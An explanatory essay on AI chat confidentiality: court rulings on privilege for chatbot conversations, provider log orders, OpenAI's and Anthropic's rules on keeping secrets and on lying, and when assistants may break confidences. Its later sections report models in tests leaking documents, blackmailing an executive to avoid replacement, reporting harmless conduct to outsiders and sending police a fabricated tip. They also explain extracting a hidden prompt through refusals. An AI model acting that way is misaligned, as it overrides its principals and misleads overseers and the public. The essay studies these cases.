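The case closest to that of Arden's director is *Tate Group Automotive v. Legacy Automotive Capital*, which the Texas Business Court decided on 3 June. Judge Grant Dorfman privately read the ChatGPT conversations of Kris Tate, a non-lawyer and the plaintiff company's principal. Dorfman protected most of them, because the Texas rule covers material prepared "by or for a party", and expressly rejected reliance on *Heppner*. The company still had to hand over a few pages that were not work product and list every document from the other side that it had shared with ChatGPT. As Kelly and colleagues observe, such a list can expose a breach of the court's confidentiality rules, which makes the win much less valuable.

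Jones Walker, a law firm, attributes the tension between *Heppner* and the civil cases more to their circumstances than to a real split. That is right about privilege, which the civil cases barely address, but less convincing about work product. In *Heppner*, Rakoff declined to follow *Shih v. Petal Card*, an earlier New York civil ruling that protected material a party had prepared without a lawyer's direction. The two rulings differ on whom the work-product doctrine is meant to protect, and that difference would remain if both cases were civil.

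In a civil suit over invoices, the director's questions would have a good chance of work-product protection in most of the courts that have ruled. The partner's memo would probably keep its work-product protection because sharing it with a chatbot is not the same as sharing it with Corbin. Any attorney-client privilege in the memo is at greater risk. These conclusions are provisional because Kelly and colleagues counted only trial-court rulings in June, and the Texas court stated that its ruling is not meant to be final.

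Lawyers' own prompts are better protected. In *Tremblay v. OpenAI* (2024), lawyers tested ChatGPT before suing and disclosed only the prompts they relied on in their complaint. The court treated the unused prompts and results as opinion work product, according to National Law Review. Expert witnesses' prompts get less protection. Minerva26's *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (2026) describes a Connecticut pollution suit in which a historian's team used GPT-4o to pick out documents for her to review. In November a judge held that the prompts were part of the basis for her opinions, so her side had to disclose them, though it had kept no complete record.

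### Orders about the other side's documents

Courts also control what a litigant may do with papers received from an opponent. In *Jeffries v. Harcros Chemicals*, residents near a Kansas City chemical plant sued its owners over emissions. A court order already limited documents marked confidential to secure AI tools. The owners asked the court to extend that limit to everything they handed over, and Magistrate Judge Angel Mitchell agreed on 25 March 2026. The parties may use closed tools, but they may not put even non-confidential documents into open ones, which are public and learn from what users submit.

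In *Jeffries v. Harcros Chemicals Inc* (U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas), the residents' best objection was that they remained free to post the same documents on a website. Mitchell answered that public AI tools could gather information on a new scale, and that nobody could effectively retrieve data from them. She added that companies would hand over more if they did not fear where it might go. The result is still odd, since a party may publish a page but not ask a public chatbot to summarise it. It also rests on the owners' description of how open tools work, which the residents never directly answered and which poorly fits a consumer account with training switched off.

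In a later Kansas case, Alan Tillman, who is representing himself in a trademark suit brought by Airbnb, kept Airbnb's confidential files in a folder on his own drive and let OpenAI's Codex agent work there. The court's order required him to certify certain safeguards in writing before he submitted such files to an AI tool. He argued that he had uploaded nothing. Robinson (2026) reports in *Kansas court says an AI agent's folder access was submission* that on 2 December 2026 a magistrate judge ruled that giving the agent access amounted to submission. She barred him from using AI on Airbnb's confidential material and made him pay some of Airbnb's costs, but refused to ban AI from the whole case. Either side may still object to the district judge.

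The order required Tillman to certify that he could delete the files from the tool, but he had also admitted that he could not certify what happened to them in the provider's backups. Under a similar order, the hypothetical law firm would face the same difficulty if its assistant could open Corbin's delivery records.

### The United Kingdom

English law defines privilege differently. Legal advice privilege protects confidential communications between lawyer and client. Litigation privilege protects confidential documents that either of them creates mainly for the purpose of litigation that has begun or is reasonably likely. The Court of Appeal confirmed in *Serious Fraud Office v ENRC* (2018) that such litigation can include a criminal prosecution. Heppner's failure to wait for his lawyers' instructions might therefore have mattered less in an English court. English courts also accept that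 someone can share a privileged document in confidence, for a limited purpose, and keep the privilege against everyone else.

Both kinds of privilege require confidentiality, and a UK tribunal has applied that requirement more strictly than most American courts. In *UK v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2026), the immigration chamber of the Upper Tribunal remarked that uploading client documents to an open tool such as ChatGPT places them in the public domain and waives privilege, whereas closed tools avoid that risk. The remark was an aside in a case about lawyers who had cited false authorities, so it does not settle the law. It also misdescribes the product, because typing into a private account does not publish anything. An English court that examined the provider's terms could well decide differently.

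### Chat logs as evidence

Heppner's documents came from his home, but a court can also order a provider to keep or produce its logs. *The New York Times* and other publishers are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement and wanted to know how often ChatGPT reproduced their articles. In May 2025 a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including chats that users had deleted. OpenAI said the order did not affect its Enterprise customers or API customers with zero data retention. The duty to preserve new logs ended that September.

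The court then ordered OpenAI to give the publishers a sample of 20 million conversations with identifying details removed, despite objections about users' privacy. A district judge upheld the order on 5 January 2026. In *Heppner*, Rakoff quoted that decision to support the view that users lack substantial privacy interests in conversations they voluntarily disclosed to a platform that keeps them in the normal course of business. Removing names helps, but someone who told ChatGPT about a lawsuit between a paint maker and its resin supplier could still be recognisable from the facts of the dispute.

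The users in that sample had no part in the dispute, but in other cases a particular person's chats are the target. Owen (2026), in *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations*, reports that a California judge ordered OpenAI to make public the chats of an 18-year-old who killed eight people in a Canadian town. Victims, their families and the government of British Columbia are suing OpenAI, which had fought to keep the logs secret. Slashdot's *Chatbot Conversations Can Become Evidence in Court* (2026) quotes a *Washington Post* article from August about "a growing number of Americans" whose private chatbot conversations have become public in court.

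Litigants can sometimes block demands for their AI conversations. On 4 June a New York trial court cancelled subpoenas to third parties for a litigant's prompts, uploads and outputs, according to Spencer Fane's *Courts Begin Shielding AI Prompts and Outputs from Discovery* (2026). But that protection covers only preparation for a lawsuit. It would not apply to a parent who told a chatbot about a drinking problem a year before any custody dispute, although the same conversation with a therapist would usually be privileged.

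### Proposals for an AI privilege

That gap is the main argument for a new privilege. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, argued in 2025 that people tell ChatGPT things they would tell a doctor, lawyer or therapist, and that the law should protect those conversations similarly. The US Supreme Court accepted a comparable argument in *Jaffee v. Redmond* (1996), which recognised a federal privilege for psychotherapy because patients will not speak frankly if a court may hear what they said. The Court included licensed social workers, partly because poorer people often turn to them. Similarly, many people now turn to a chatbot because they cannot afford a professional.

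The law professor Ira Robbins argues in "Against an AI Privilege" (2025), which Rakoff relied on, that recognised privileges require "a trusting human relationship", such as one with a licensed professional who owes duties and can face discipline. A legislature could partly meet this objection by imposing duties on the provider, as in Balkin's proposal for information fiduciaries. Limiting the privilege's scope would be harder, because a client consults a lawyer about legal matters, whereas one chat history may contain a recipe, a confession and a business plan, with no trained professional to separate them.

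Every privilege also keeps evidence from the courts, and a privilege for conversations with an assistant would keep out some evidence about the provider. If the Tumbler Ridge conversations were privileged, the families might be unable to show how ChatGPT had responded. Such a privilege would need an exception for suits over how the product behaved, as well as the usual one for people who seek help in committing a crime.

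A narrower reform looks easier to defend. Courts could follow *Warner* on work product, and legislatures could protect conversations in which someone seeks legal or medical help from a provider that has accepted a duty of confidentiality. That would help the parent with the drinking problem without protecting everything else people type.

### What an assistant should tell the user

An assistant should warn a user who appears to be in a legal dispute or under investigation and is about to reveal something relevant to the case, if the user can still act on the warning. Signs include a subpoena, an arrest, a letter from an opposing lawyer, or a document headed "privileged". One or two sentences are enough, such as "Sharing your lawyer's advice with me could weaken its legal protection. You may want to ask your lawyer before going further." If the user still wants to continue, the assistant should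 normally help.

The warning comes late for Arden's director, because the memo is already in the conversation. The assistant can still suggest that the director tell the partner promptly and add no more facts to the chat in the meantime. It should not suggest deleting the chat. Someone who expects a lawsuit generally has to preserve relevant evidence, and destroying it can bring penalties that do more harm than anything in the chat would have.

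The assistant can truthfully say that it is not a lawyer, that the provider may store the conversation, and that a court might order someone to produce it. It should not promise that a chat is privileged, that nobody else will see it, or that a deleted copy is gone. Nor should it tell the user that they have already waived privilege, because that depends on the court, the contract and whether a lawyer directed the use, and the assistant usually knows none of these. If the operator states in the system prompt that it has a zero-retention agreement, the assistant can pass that on as the operator's statement, since it cannot check the provider's servers itself.

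A warning that a conversation may not be confidential can also be used against the user. Rakoff held the privacy policy against Heppner because it put users on notice, and used Claude's statement that it was not a lawyer in the same way. A prosecutor could argue that a user who continued after reading a clear warning had no expectation of confidentiality. The assistant therefore needs to give the warning before the user discloses anything sensitive, and to offer an alternative, such as calling the lawyer first or asking a general question that leaves out the facts.

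Attaching such a warning to every reply would make it useless, because users couldn't use it to distinguish a risky request, such as drafting a confession, from a harmless question about gardening. Heppner's case suggests that general notice achieves little, since he had agreed to a policy that disclosed the risk and still created 31 documents. Broader evidence comes from medicine, where a 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug-safety alerts. Chatbot users may behave differently, but there is little reason to expect them to read warnings more carefully than clinicians do.

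Repeated warnings would also drive away some of the people who most need help. A tenant fighting an eviction without a lawyer might close the chat for fear of a subpoena and lose the only advice available, even though a court that followed *Warner* would probably have protected the conversation.

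## Declining to reveal a secret without lying

When an opponent asks about a client's secrets, a lawyer may refuse to answer, but the American Bar Association's Model Rule 4.1 forbids a lawyer to knowingly make a false statement of material fact to a third person. Keeping quiet is harder for an AI assistant, because it has to reply to every message and users can rephrase the same question hundreds of times. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published rules on how their models should decline. The two companies agree about most cases, but not about whether a model may ever lie to protect a secret.

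### OpenAI's confidentiality rule

The October 2025 *Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2025) includes a rule headed "Do not reveal privileged information". Here "privileged" covers OpenAI's unpublished policies, system messages, the model's hidden reasoning, and private content that an operator or user has supplied through messages, files or connected accounts. This differs from the word's legal meaning. Birch's complaint about the resin falls under the rule because the law firm connected the mailbox that holds it. The definition doesn't depend on what Birch expected when it confided in the firm, so the firm could authorise the assistant to disclose the complaint even though the firm's duty to Birch forbids this.

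If nobody has specified what can be shared, the assistant should use its judgment and lean towards treating the content as confidential. It may normally tell users what it is, what it can do, which tools it has and when its knowledge ends, but it should not reveal the wording or full details of its instructions. OpenAI compares the assistant to a customer service agent who has studied a training manual and uses it to answer questions without disclosing its text, structure or existence.

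Paraphrases count as disclosure if someone could use them to reconstruct the original. A user who can't get the system prompt might ask for its section headings, a flow chart of how the assistant decides, or a translation into French. Rule 1.6 sets a similarly strict standard for lawyers.

OpenAI illustrates the rule with a bot for an invented company, Acme. The bot's instructions say that it cannot give refunds, which an in-store associate must approve, and that it should use empathetic language when explaining this. Acme allows the bot to share the first point but not the second. If a customer demands to see the instructions, the bot should reply that it can't do that and offer other help. OpenAI counts it as a violation if the bot says that it can't reveal its system message "verbatim or in a paraphrased form", presumably because this confirms that the message exists and repeats part of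 it. If the customer then asks whether the bot can give refunds, it should say that it can't and that a store associate must approve them, because the customer needs to know this to get any further.

A hidden instruction can also mislead a user who never asks about it. Suppose an operator has told the assistant to use only metric units, and a user asks how far away the sun is in miles. OpenAI wants the assistant to say that it can't answer in miles and then give the distance in kilometres. Switching units without comment would be a violation. But OpenAI makes an exception if the operator has explicitly marked the instruction as confidential.

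The rule also covers what the assistant does with tools. Before each tool call that involves sensitive data, it should make four checks. Suppose the partner asks the assistant to use an outside scheduling service to find a date for questioning Arden's warehouse supervisor:

- How sensitive is the information? The service needs to know when the supervisor is free, but not that she is having chemotherapy.
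- Is the recipient trustworthy, and will its answer contain sensitive information? The firm may have no contract with the service, and the reply may show other people's appointments.
- What side effects will the call have? The service might email an invitation to everyone involved, with the assistant's notes attached.
- Does the user's request cover this sharing? The partner asked for a date, and did not ask the assistant to give Corbin's lawyer a reason.

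If the assistant is unsure, it should ask the user or avoid the call. It should be just as careful about changing a folder's sharing settings or approving a connection between two accounts, since either can expose a secret without sending it anywhere.

### The revision of October 2026

OpenAI has revised the Spec several times since. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the August 2026 update added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". A larger revision followed on 29 October. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI describes it as a reorganisation around five values, including honesty and harm minimisation.

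The main addition to OpenAI's Model Spec on confidentiality is a section on how models should use memories, earlier conversations and material from tools. Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, considers it the most interesting part for teams that use ChatGPT's memory or build agents. Loupia (2026), in *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions*, describes one of the new examples. A user who has mentioned a pregnancy in one chat asks ChatGPT in another to write to colleagues about changing restaurants, and ChatGPT must not mention the pregnancy in the message.

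In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz compares the old and new texts and finds the chain of command fundamentally unchanged and the two versions similar in philosophy and practice. The description of the top-level rules, which no operator or user can override, now puts more emphasis on not exposing private personal information. He complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and teach the model little about difficult cases.

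The restaurant message seems open to that criticism, since hardly anyone would think it right to announce the pregnancy. The case would be harder if a colleague asked why the user wanted to change restaurants. The assistant could suggest replying that the user would rather eat somewhere else this time, which is true but incomplete. Inventing a fish allergy would protect the secret better, because the colleague would stop wondering, but it would be a lie.

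### Anthropic's constitution

In its January 2026 constitution, Anthropic asks Claude to behave as a highly ethical professional would, which includes responsibly handling any information and access entrusted to it. An operator may have Claude keep its system prompt confidential or decline to name the model behind a product, but Claude should not deny being Claude.

Some protections for users apply whatever the operator wants. Claude should always be willing to tell users what it can't help with, even if it can't say why, so they can look for help elsewhere. Anthropic also says Claude should basically never lie to or actively deceive anyone it interacts with. This rules out white lies and true statements chosen to create a false impression. Honesty isn't an absolute constraint in the constitution, but Anthropic describes it as close to one.

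"Anyone" includes people who are not Claude's principals. If Claude corresponded with Corbin's lawyer on the firm's behalf, the lawyer could not give it orders, but Claude would still have to answer the lawyer honestly or openly decline to answer. The norm applies to what Claude sincerely asserts for itself, so whether Claude may help a user write a white lie in the user's own name depends less on this norm than on whom the lie might harm.

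In OpenAI's October 2025 Model Spec, "Do not lie" is a default that an explicit instruction from OpenAI, an operator or a user can override, whereas the confidentiality rule has the highest level of authority. In one example, an operator has told a bot called Fred that it runs on GPT-4, but does not want users to know. If a user asks, OpenAI allows Fred to say it isn't sure. This is a lie, because Fred has been told the answer, and it protects only a supplier's name. OpenAI warns that operators who use its models to mislead people may break its usage policies, but it does not expect the model to enforce them. Under Anthropic's rules, Fred could decline to answer but could not claim not to know.

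Both companies admit that their models don't always behave as these documents describe. Cornelißen quotes OpenAI's statement that its production models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec, and Anthropic gives a similar warning about Claude.

### What a refusal gives away

A refusal can disclose the secret it is meant to protect. Suppose a user thinks there is a 10% chance that an assistant's instructions contain "delve", a word chatbots are known for overusing, and asks whether they do. The assistant truthfully says "no" if the word is absent and refuses to answer if it is present. Among 1,000 such assistants, 100 would have the word and refuse, and the other 900 would say "no". A refusal therefore raises the user's estimate from 10% to 100%.

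The assistant can reduce the leak by sometimes refusing when it has nothing to hide. If *p* is the user's initial probability, and the assistant always refuses when the word is present and refuses a fraction *r* of the time when it is absent, the probability after a refusal is *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*r*). With *p* at 10%, this gives:

| How often the assistant refuses when the word is absent | Probability that the word is present, after one refusal |
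|---|---|
| Never | 100% |
| 10% of the time | 53% |
| Half the time | 18% |
| Always | 10% |

Only the policy in the last row hides the secret. Refusing half the time offers less protection when the user can ask again. If the assistant decides afresh each time, five refusals in a row raise the probability that the word is present to 78%, while a single "no" shows that it is absent. A reply hides a secret only if it is equally likely whatever the secret is. This applies to everything the user can observe about the reply, so an unusually stiff or slow refusal can also reveal the secret.

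Government agencies have had the same problem. In 1975 the journalist Harriet Phillippi asked the CIA for records of its attempts to suppress stories about the *Glomar Explorer*, a ship built to recover a sunken Soviet submarine. The CIA replied that it could neither confirm nor deny that such records existed. Lawyers now call this a Glomar response. It hides whether records exist only if the agency also gives it when there are none.

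The firm's assistant could make this mistake with Birch's secret. Arden's director might use the firm's client website to ask the assistant whether the firm has heard any other complaints about Corbin's resin. Before Birch's owner confided in the firm, the assistant would have said it could find none. If it now says "I can't discuss that", the director can guess that someone has complained.

The firm should therefore have the assistant tell every client who asks such a question, "I don't discuss what other clients may have told the firm." This answer is true whether or not anyone has complained, and it satisfies Anthropic's requirement that users should know what Claude can't help with. It has to be general, because "I can't answer questions about Birch" would reveal that the firm has dealings with Birch. An assistant with no access to other clients' folders could truthfully say so.

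OpenAI points out that a refusal reveals at most one bit of information, the amount in a yes-or-no answer, but that a determined user can reconstruct a whole instruction by guessing each next word and watching for refusals. An attacker could go faster by asking whether the next word is in the first half of the dictionary, then halving the remaining list with each question. If the assistant says "no" to wrong guesses and refuses to answer right ones, 16 questions are enough to find one word among 50,000. A 20-word instruction would take at most 320 questions, which a simple program could ask in a few minutes. Because ordinary English is predictable, an attacker would need even fewer.

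### Whether an assistant may lie as a last resort

OpenAI's October 2025 Spec ranks the possible outcomes from best to worst: a good answer, a refusal, a lie of omission, a lie of commission, and revealing confidential information. It shows how an assistant might move down this list when its instructions ban the word "delve" and describe the ban as strictly confidential.

The user first asks whether the instructions include "delve". The assistant should refuse, which reveals nothing because it would also refuse if the word were absent. The user then asks whether the assistant recognises the words "Never use the word". Refusing now would confirm the guess, because the assistant would have answered normally if the guess were wrong. OpenAI therefore wants it to say that the words could be the start of a phrase or part of a longer quotation, and to ask for more context. If the user insists on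 a yes or no answer about whether it has seen the text recently, it should say "no".

OpenAI allows an assistant to lie to protect a secret only when the lie is strictly necessary to protect information that higher-level instructions explicitly designate as confidential, or when the user is clearly acting in bad faith to extract those instructions. It doesn't allow lies to protect instructions that are only implicitly confidential. If an operator bans the word "delve" without asking for secrecy, and a user asks whether the assistant is allowed to use it, the assistant should say that it can't. That answer reveals an instruction, but OpenAI sees no strong expectation of privacy in this case and considers a refusal to answer excessive.

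The case for allowing the lie is stronger than the "delve" example suggests. Some of OpenAI's detailed policies on dangerous information themselves contain dangerous information. A user might also describe mixing three chemicals in a particular order and ask whether the assistant knows of any use for this, hoping to confirm a recipe for a chemical weapon. A refusal would confirm it. One person who obtains a secret this way can publish it to everyone, whereas the lie deceives someone who was trying to trick the assistant. OpenAI expects such exchanges to be extremely rare in normal use. The lie also spares other users some inconvenience, because the assistant can keep answering ordinary questions about phrases and chemicals instead of refusing them all for consistency.

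OpenAI compares the assistant to a "high-integrity employee" who answers as if they did not know the secret. That comparison is less convincing because professions that take confidentiality seriously expect their members to decline to answer. A lawyer who told Corbin's lawyer that no other client had complained would breach Rule 4.1 if the fact were material, even if they lied out of loyalty to Birch. OpenAI's categories are also lenient. In the chemical example, it classes "I'm not aware of any such applications" as a lie of omission, although the statement is false.

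*The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, by Mowshowitz, quotes Anthropic's main argument for honesty, which is that as AIs become more capable and influential, people will need to be able to trust what they say about the world and about the AIs themselves. An employee's lie affects one conversation, but a provider that trains a model to lie in certain situations sets a policy for everyone who uses it. The model also has to recognise bad faith, which is hard because honest people sometimes ask suspicious-looking questions. For example, a shopper might demand a yes or no on whether a store's assistant has orders to promote the store's own brand. This can look like an attempt to extract the prompt, but the answer could reasonably affect what the shopper buys.

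The earlier calculation further weakens the case for lying. If an assistant says "no" whether or not its instructions contain "delve", a user who knows this learns nothing, and the probability stays at 10%. The same is true if the assistant refuses to answer in both cases. So if the user has read OpenAI's published policy, a lie hides the secret no better than a consistent refusal. Lying has an advantage only with users who believe the "no" and are therefore deceived, including some who weren't trying to extract a secret and wanted a straight answer.

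An assistant that refuses consistently has to refuse even when it has nothing to hide. This drawback is small for system prompts. If a user asks whether it recognises "Never use the word", the assistant could discuss the phrase and add that it doesn't say whether any text appears in its instructions. That remark is true whether or not the phrase appears there, and a user who only wanted to place a quotation still gets help. The assistant would need to add the same remark whenever a user asked that sort of question, including in products with no confidential prompt.

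Chemical recipes are a harder case because refusing to assess a dangerous one can confirm it. To avoid this, the assistant would have to decline to assess a wide range of detailed procedures, most of them harmless, and chemists would lose useful help. The case for OpenAI's exception is strongest here, though a provider could still try a consistent refusal for a narrow class of procedures before training the model to lie. For Acme's refund script, GPT-4's name or a client's secret, Anthropic's rule is better because an honest refusal can protect the information just as well.

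### Secrets about other people that the user supplies

Besides keeping secrets from users, the assistant is asked to help with secrets that users share about other people. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user uploads an alumni directory and asks for a spreadsheet of names, class years and phone numbers. OpenAI wants the assistant to produce the spreadsheet and counts a refusal as a violation.

The assistant can reformat a directory the user supplies, although under the Spec's privacy rule it should not provide private information about people, such as the Toronto mayor's personal phone number, even if it is available online. The user already has the directory, and OpenAI reasons that reformatting it adds little risk, particularly since many ordinary programs could do the same job. OpenAI tells the assistant to assume that users have the rights and permissions to provide what they upload, because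 its terms of use forbid them to violate other people's rights. It adds that the model will often lack the context to judge, and leaves misuse to measures outside the model, such as monitoring for unusual activity and acting on reports.

The obvious objection is that having information does not give someone the right to use it for any purpose. The graduates probably gave their numbers so that old classmates could reach them. Under contextual integrity, that purpose is a condition on how the numbers may be shared, and it still applies when a salesman borrows his cousin's copy. OpenAI's terms bind the salesman, but the graduates never agreed to them and would probably never learn that he had broken them. The added risk is not always small, either. Looking up one number in a printed directory takes a minute, while a spreadsheet of 8,000 numbers makes it practical to text everyone. Other software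 could also produce the spreadsheet, but an assistant makes the job easy for people who would not have known how.

An assistant that demanded proof of permission would be nearly useless for everyday problems that involve other people. Someone who asks how to support a friend with depression, or how to answer an angry email from a sister, has to reveal things about a person who hasn't agreed to it. People discuss such matters with other friends all the time, and the norms of friendship often allow it. The assistant also couldn't verify a claim of permission, so asking for one would mostly inconvenience honest users, since dishonest users would just say yes.

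OpenAI's assumption is therefore a reasonable default when the assistant returns the material to the person who supplied it, but it is less reasonable when the information will go to someone new. OpenAI limits the exception to transforming information, so the assistant could turn the directory into a spreadsheet but would need to apply the four checks before texting every graduate. The exception also doesn't cover adding private details that the upload lacks, so the privacy rule would apply again if the user asked the assistant to search the web for the graduates' home addresses.

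The assistant should also drop the assumption when there is evidence against it. Corbin's misdirected email to its own lawyer is clear evidence that the firm may have no right to use it, and a user may admit to copying a file without permission. Most clues are weaker than these. If the directory's cover says "for members' personal use only", the assistant should probably make the spreadsheet and mention the restriction, since most people who want such a list are likely to be organising a reunion. If the user then asks for a sales pitch to go with it, the assistant has good reason to stop and ask whether the school allows that.

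## When an assistant may break a confidence

Lawyers, doctors and therapists may sometimes reveal a secret to prevent serious harm, and in some cases they must. An assistant that reads the same files will come across the same emergencies. Suppose that while collecting Arden's delivery records, the law firm's assistant opens an email in which Arden's plant manager tells the director that solvent has been leaking into a village's wells since March and that nobody has told the village.

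### What the professions permit and require

The American Bar Association's *Rule 1.6* lists seven exceptions to a lawyer's duty of confidentiality. All of them permit disclosure and none requires it. The lawyer may reveal only as much as seems reasonably necessary, and the official comments advise trying to persuade the client to act first. Other rules go further:

| Exception | Effect | Trigger |
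|---|---|---|
| Rule 1.6(b)(1) | Permits | Reasonably certain death or substantial bodily harm |
| Rule 1.6(b)(2) and (3) | Permits | A client's crime or fraud that uses the lawyer's services and is reasonably certain to cause substantial financial injury |
| Rule 1.6(b)(4) to (7) | Permits | The lawyer needs ethics advice, has to answer an accusation, must obey another law or a court order, or is checking for conflicts of interest |
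| *Tarasoff* duty | Requires reasonable care, which may mean disclosure | A patient poses a serious danger of violence to someone |
| Child-abuse reporting laws | Require | A listed professional has reasonable suspicion |
| Crime-fraud exception | Lets a court compel disclosure | A client used the lawyer's advice to further a crime or fraud |

The leak could fall under Rule 1.6(b)(1), which does not require a crime. The comments give the similar example of a client who accidentally discharged toxic waste into a town's water supply. The partner could alert the authorities if the water poses a substantial risk of grave illness and telling them is necessary to reduce that risk.

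The answer can depend on which state's version of the rule applies. Kansas Courts' *Rule 240 1.6* lets a lawyer break a confidence to prevent the client from committing a crime, which would cover a planned theft but may not cover an accidental leak. Vermont's *Vt. R. Prof. Cond. 1.6* says a lawyer "must reveal" what is necessary to prevent a criminal act likely to kill or badly injure someone else, so a Vermont lawyer would have to work out whether leaving the leak alone is a crime.

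The therapists' duty comes from a case about the 1969 killing of Tatiana Tarasoff. Her parents alleged that her killer, Prosenjit Poddar, had told a university psychologist two months earlier that he meant to kill her. Campus police briefly detained Poddar at the psychologist's request, then released him because he appeared rational. Nobody warned Tarasoff. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of University of California* (1976), a majority of the Supreme Court of California held that therapists must use reasonable care to protect another person when they conclude, or by their profession's standards should conclude, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence to that person. This may mean warning the victim, calling the police or doing something else. The Texas Supreme Court, by contrast, declined in 1999 to impose a duty to warn, although Texas law allows therapists to alert the police.

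Child-abuse laws set a lower threshold. Every US state requires certain professionals, such as teachers and doctors, to report suspected abuse, and protects those who do so in good faith. Federal law also requires providers of online services to report child sexual abuse material that they find, though it doesn't require them to search for it. These reports go to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which passes them to the police. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page counts 126,597 such reports in the first half of 2026. OpenAI's *Report on Child Safety Reporting* explains that several reports may concern the same user.

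The crime-fraud exception limits privilege but leaves the duty of confidentiality in place. If Arden's director had asked the partner for help backdating inspection records to hide the leak, a judge could order the firm to hand over that exchange. The exception would not allow the partner, or the assistant, to send it to a prosecutor unasked.

### Telling the user, the operator or an outsider

Telling the partner about the email breaks no confidence, because the partner is allowed to read Arden's file. Telling the firm's ethics partner, or the company that provides the model, reveals the secret to someone new, though that person probably has duties of their own. Writing to the village or an environmental agency reveals it to people outside the group Arden trusted, and this can't be undone.

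In its October 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI wants the assistant to respond to imminent danger by giving safety advice and suggesting emergency services, without acting outside the conversation. The model may pursue only goals that follow from its instructions, and OpenAI explicitly bars it from adopting whistleblowing as a goal of its own. If two of the Spec's top-level rules conflict, the model should default to inaction. An operator can still create a channel for reports. If the firm instructs its assistant to report dangers to the ethics partner, those reports are part of its assigned work.

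Anthropic wants Claude to raise concerns in the conversation, propose alternatives or decline to take part. When someone's life is at risk, Claude should always point users to emergency services, whatever the operator prefers. If a principal with the authority to do so has set up a reporting channel, Claude may use it. Claude should also tell its principals about dangerous behaviour by AI systems, including its own, without being asked.

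Anthropic is more ambivalent than OpenAI about an assistant reporting to outsiders. It accepts that Claude could in principle be right to report severe human misconduct to an outside body without permission, once it has tried everything else. For now, Anthropic wants Claude to treat this as essentially ruled out, because Claude's judgment isn't good enough, mistakes could do great harm, and society has no arrangements for handling such reports. Anthropic concedes that an exemplary human professional might act differently.

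Under either company's rules, the firm's assistant should tell the partner about the wells at once, even though the partner asked only for delivery records. It should refuse to help hide the leak. If an inspector asked about the leak, the assistant could decline to answer but should not deny it. If the partner read the warning and told the assistant to carry on, and the firm had set up no other channel for raising concerns, the assistant could do nothing more for the village.

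### What models did in tests

Some models went much further before these rules took their current form. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 describes simulations in which a model worked inside a company and could use tools such as email. Its system prompt urged it to act boldly on values such as integrity and public welfare. In one run, Opus 4 found evidence of plans to falsify a drug trial and emailed US regulators about it. Anthropic wrote that Opus 4 would frequently take such bold action when users were engaged in egregious wrongdoing and the prompt encouraged initiative, sometimes locking users out of systems or writing to journalists. The card gives examples but no rate.

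The software developer Theo Browne then built SnitchBench, which presents models with a similar medical fraud under varying prompts and tools. Models from other companies also contacted the authorities. Agrawal, Xiao and colleagues tested a wider range of staged misconduct in *Why Do Language Model Agents Whistleblow?* (2025). Reporting rates varied widely between model families. A prompt to act morally raised the rate substantially, while a more complex task, or more tools and a detailed workflow, lowered it. Rates from a test whose prompt urges boldness therefore can't predict how often an assistant in an ordinary office would report misconduct.

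Anthropic's tests with Petri, its automated auditing tool, give more reason to worry about models' judgment. In October 2025, the company reported that models sometimes tried to blow the whistle on plainly harmless conduct, such as dumping clean water into the ocean or putting sugar in candy. The models reacted to the outward signs of a scandal, such as secrecy and complicit managers, without checking whether anyone would be hurt.

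Models have also revealed secrets, or threatened to, for reasons unrelated to the public good. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch, Wright and colleagues gave 16 models control of a simulated company's email. In some runs, the model was given a goal that conflicted with the company's new direction, and an outsider who shared that goal asked for confidential documents. Models from every developer tested took harmful actions in at least some runs, including leaking such documents. In another scenario, the model learned from the company's email that the executive planning to replace it was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose the affair in 96% of runs. The scenario left the model few other ways to avoid replacement, so the 96% figure isn't an estimate of everyday behaviour. Anthropic reports substantial progress on the blackmail test in a 2026 post on its Alignment Science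 Blog.

### The false tip in Philadelphia

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a police force false information about a real killing. The model was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected webpages, and one page described an unsolved homicide and had a form for tips. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed the case on 9 October as one of several in which Claude had submitted sensitive forms or worked around restrictions on real websites.

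According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Claude's instructions barred it from logging in, entering personal data or submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms. Claude wrote, "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area", and named the street, although the page did not describe a perpetrator.

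Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to the police, who learned of it only when Anthropic told them in October. The police called the delay unacceptable. Anthropic judged that the incidents had minimal real-world impact, and switched off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

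Claude had no secret to reveal and no evidence of a crime, so this was not whistleblowing. But it shows that an agent that can fill in web forms can contact the police, whether or not anyone intended it to. The invented tip also reads like one from an honest but vague witness, so a detective who received it would have had to spend time finding out that nobody had seen anything.

### When the provider calls the police

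Providers can read conversations that no operator or professional supervises, and some already report users. Gizmodo reported that, under OpenAI's policy before the Tumbler Ridge shooting, software flagged conversations in which someone seemed to be planning to harm others, and human reviewers could alert the police if they found an imminent threat.

OpenAI's software flagged an account belonging to Jesse Van Rootselaar, who later killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge. Staff reviewed the account and banned it in June 2025, eight months before the shooting, but did not tell the police. In a letter to Canada's AI minister sixteen days after the shooting, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote that reviewers had found no "credible and imminent planning". The company had since made its criteria more flexible, because a user may never mention the target, means and timing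 of an attack. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would have referred the account under the new criteria. The company had also discovered that Van Rootselaar had used a second account, despite OpenAI's system for detecting banned users who return.

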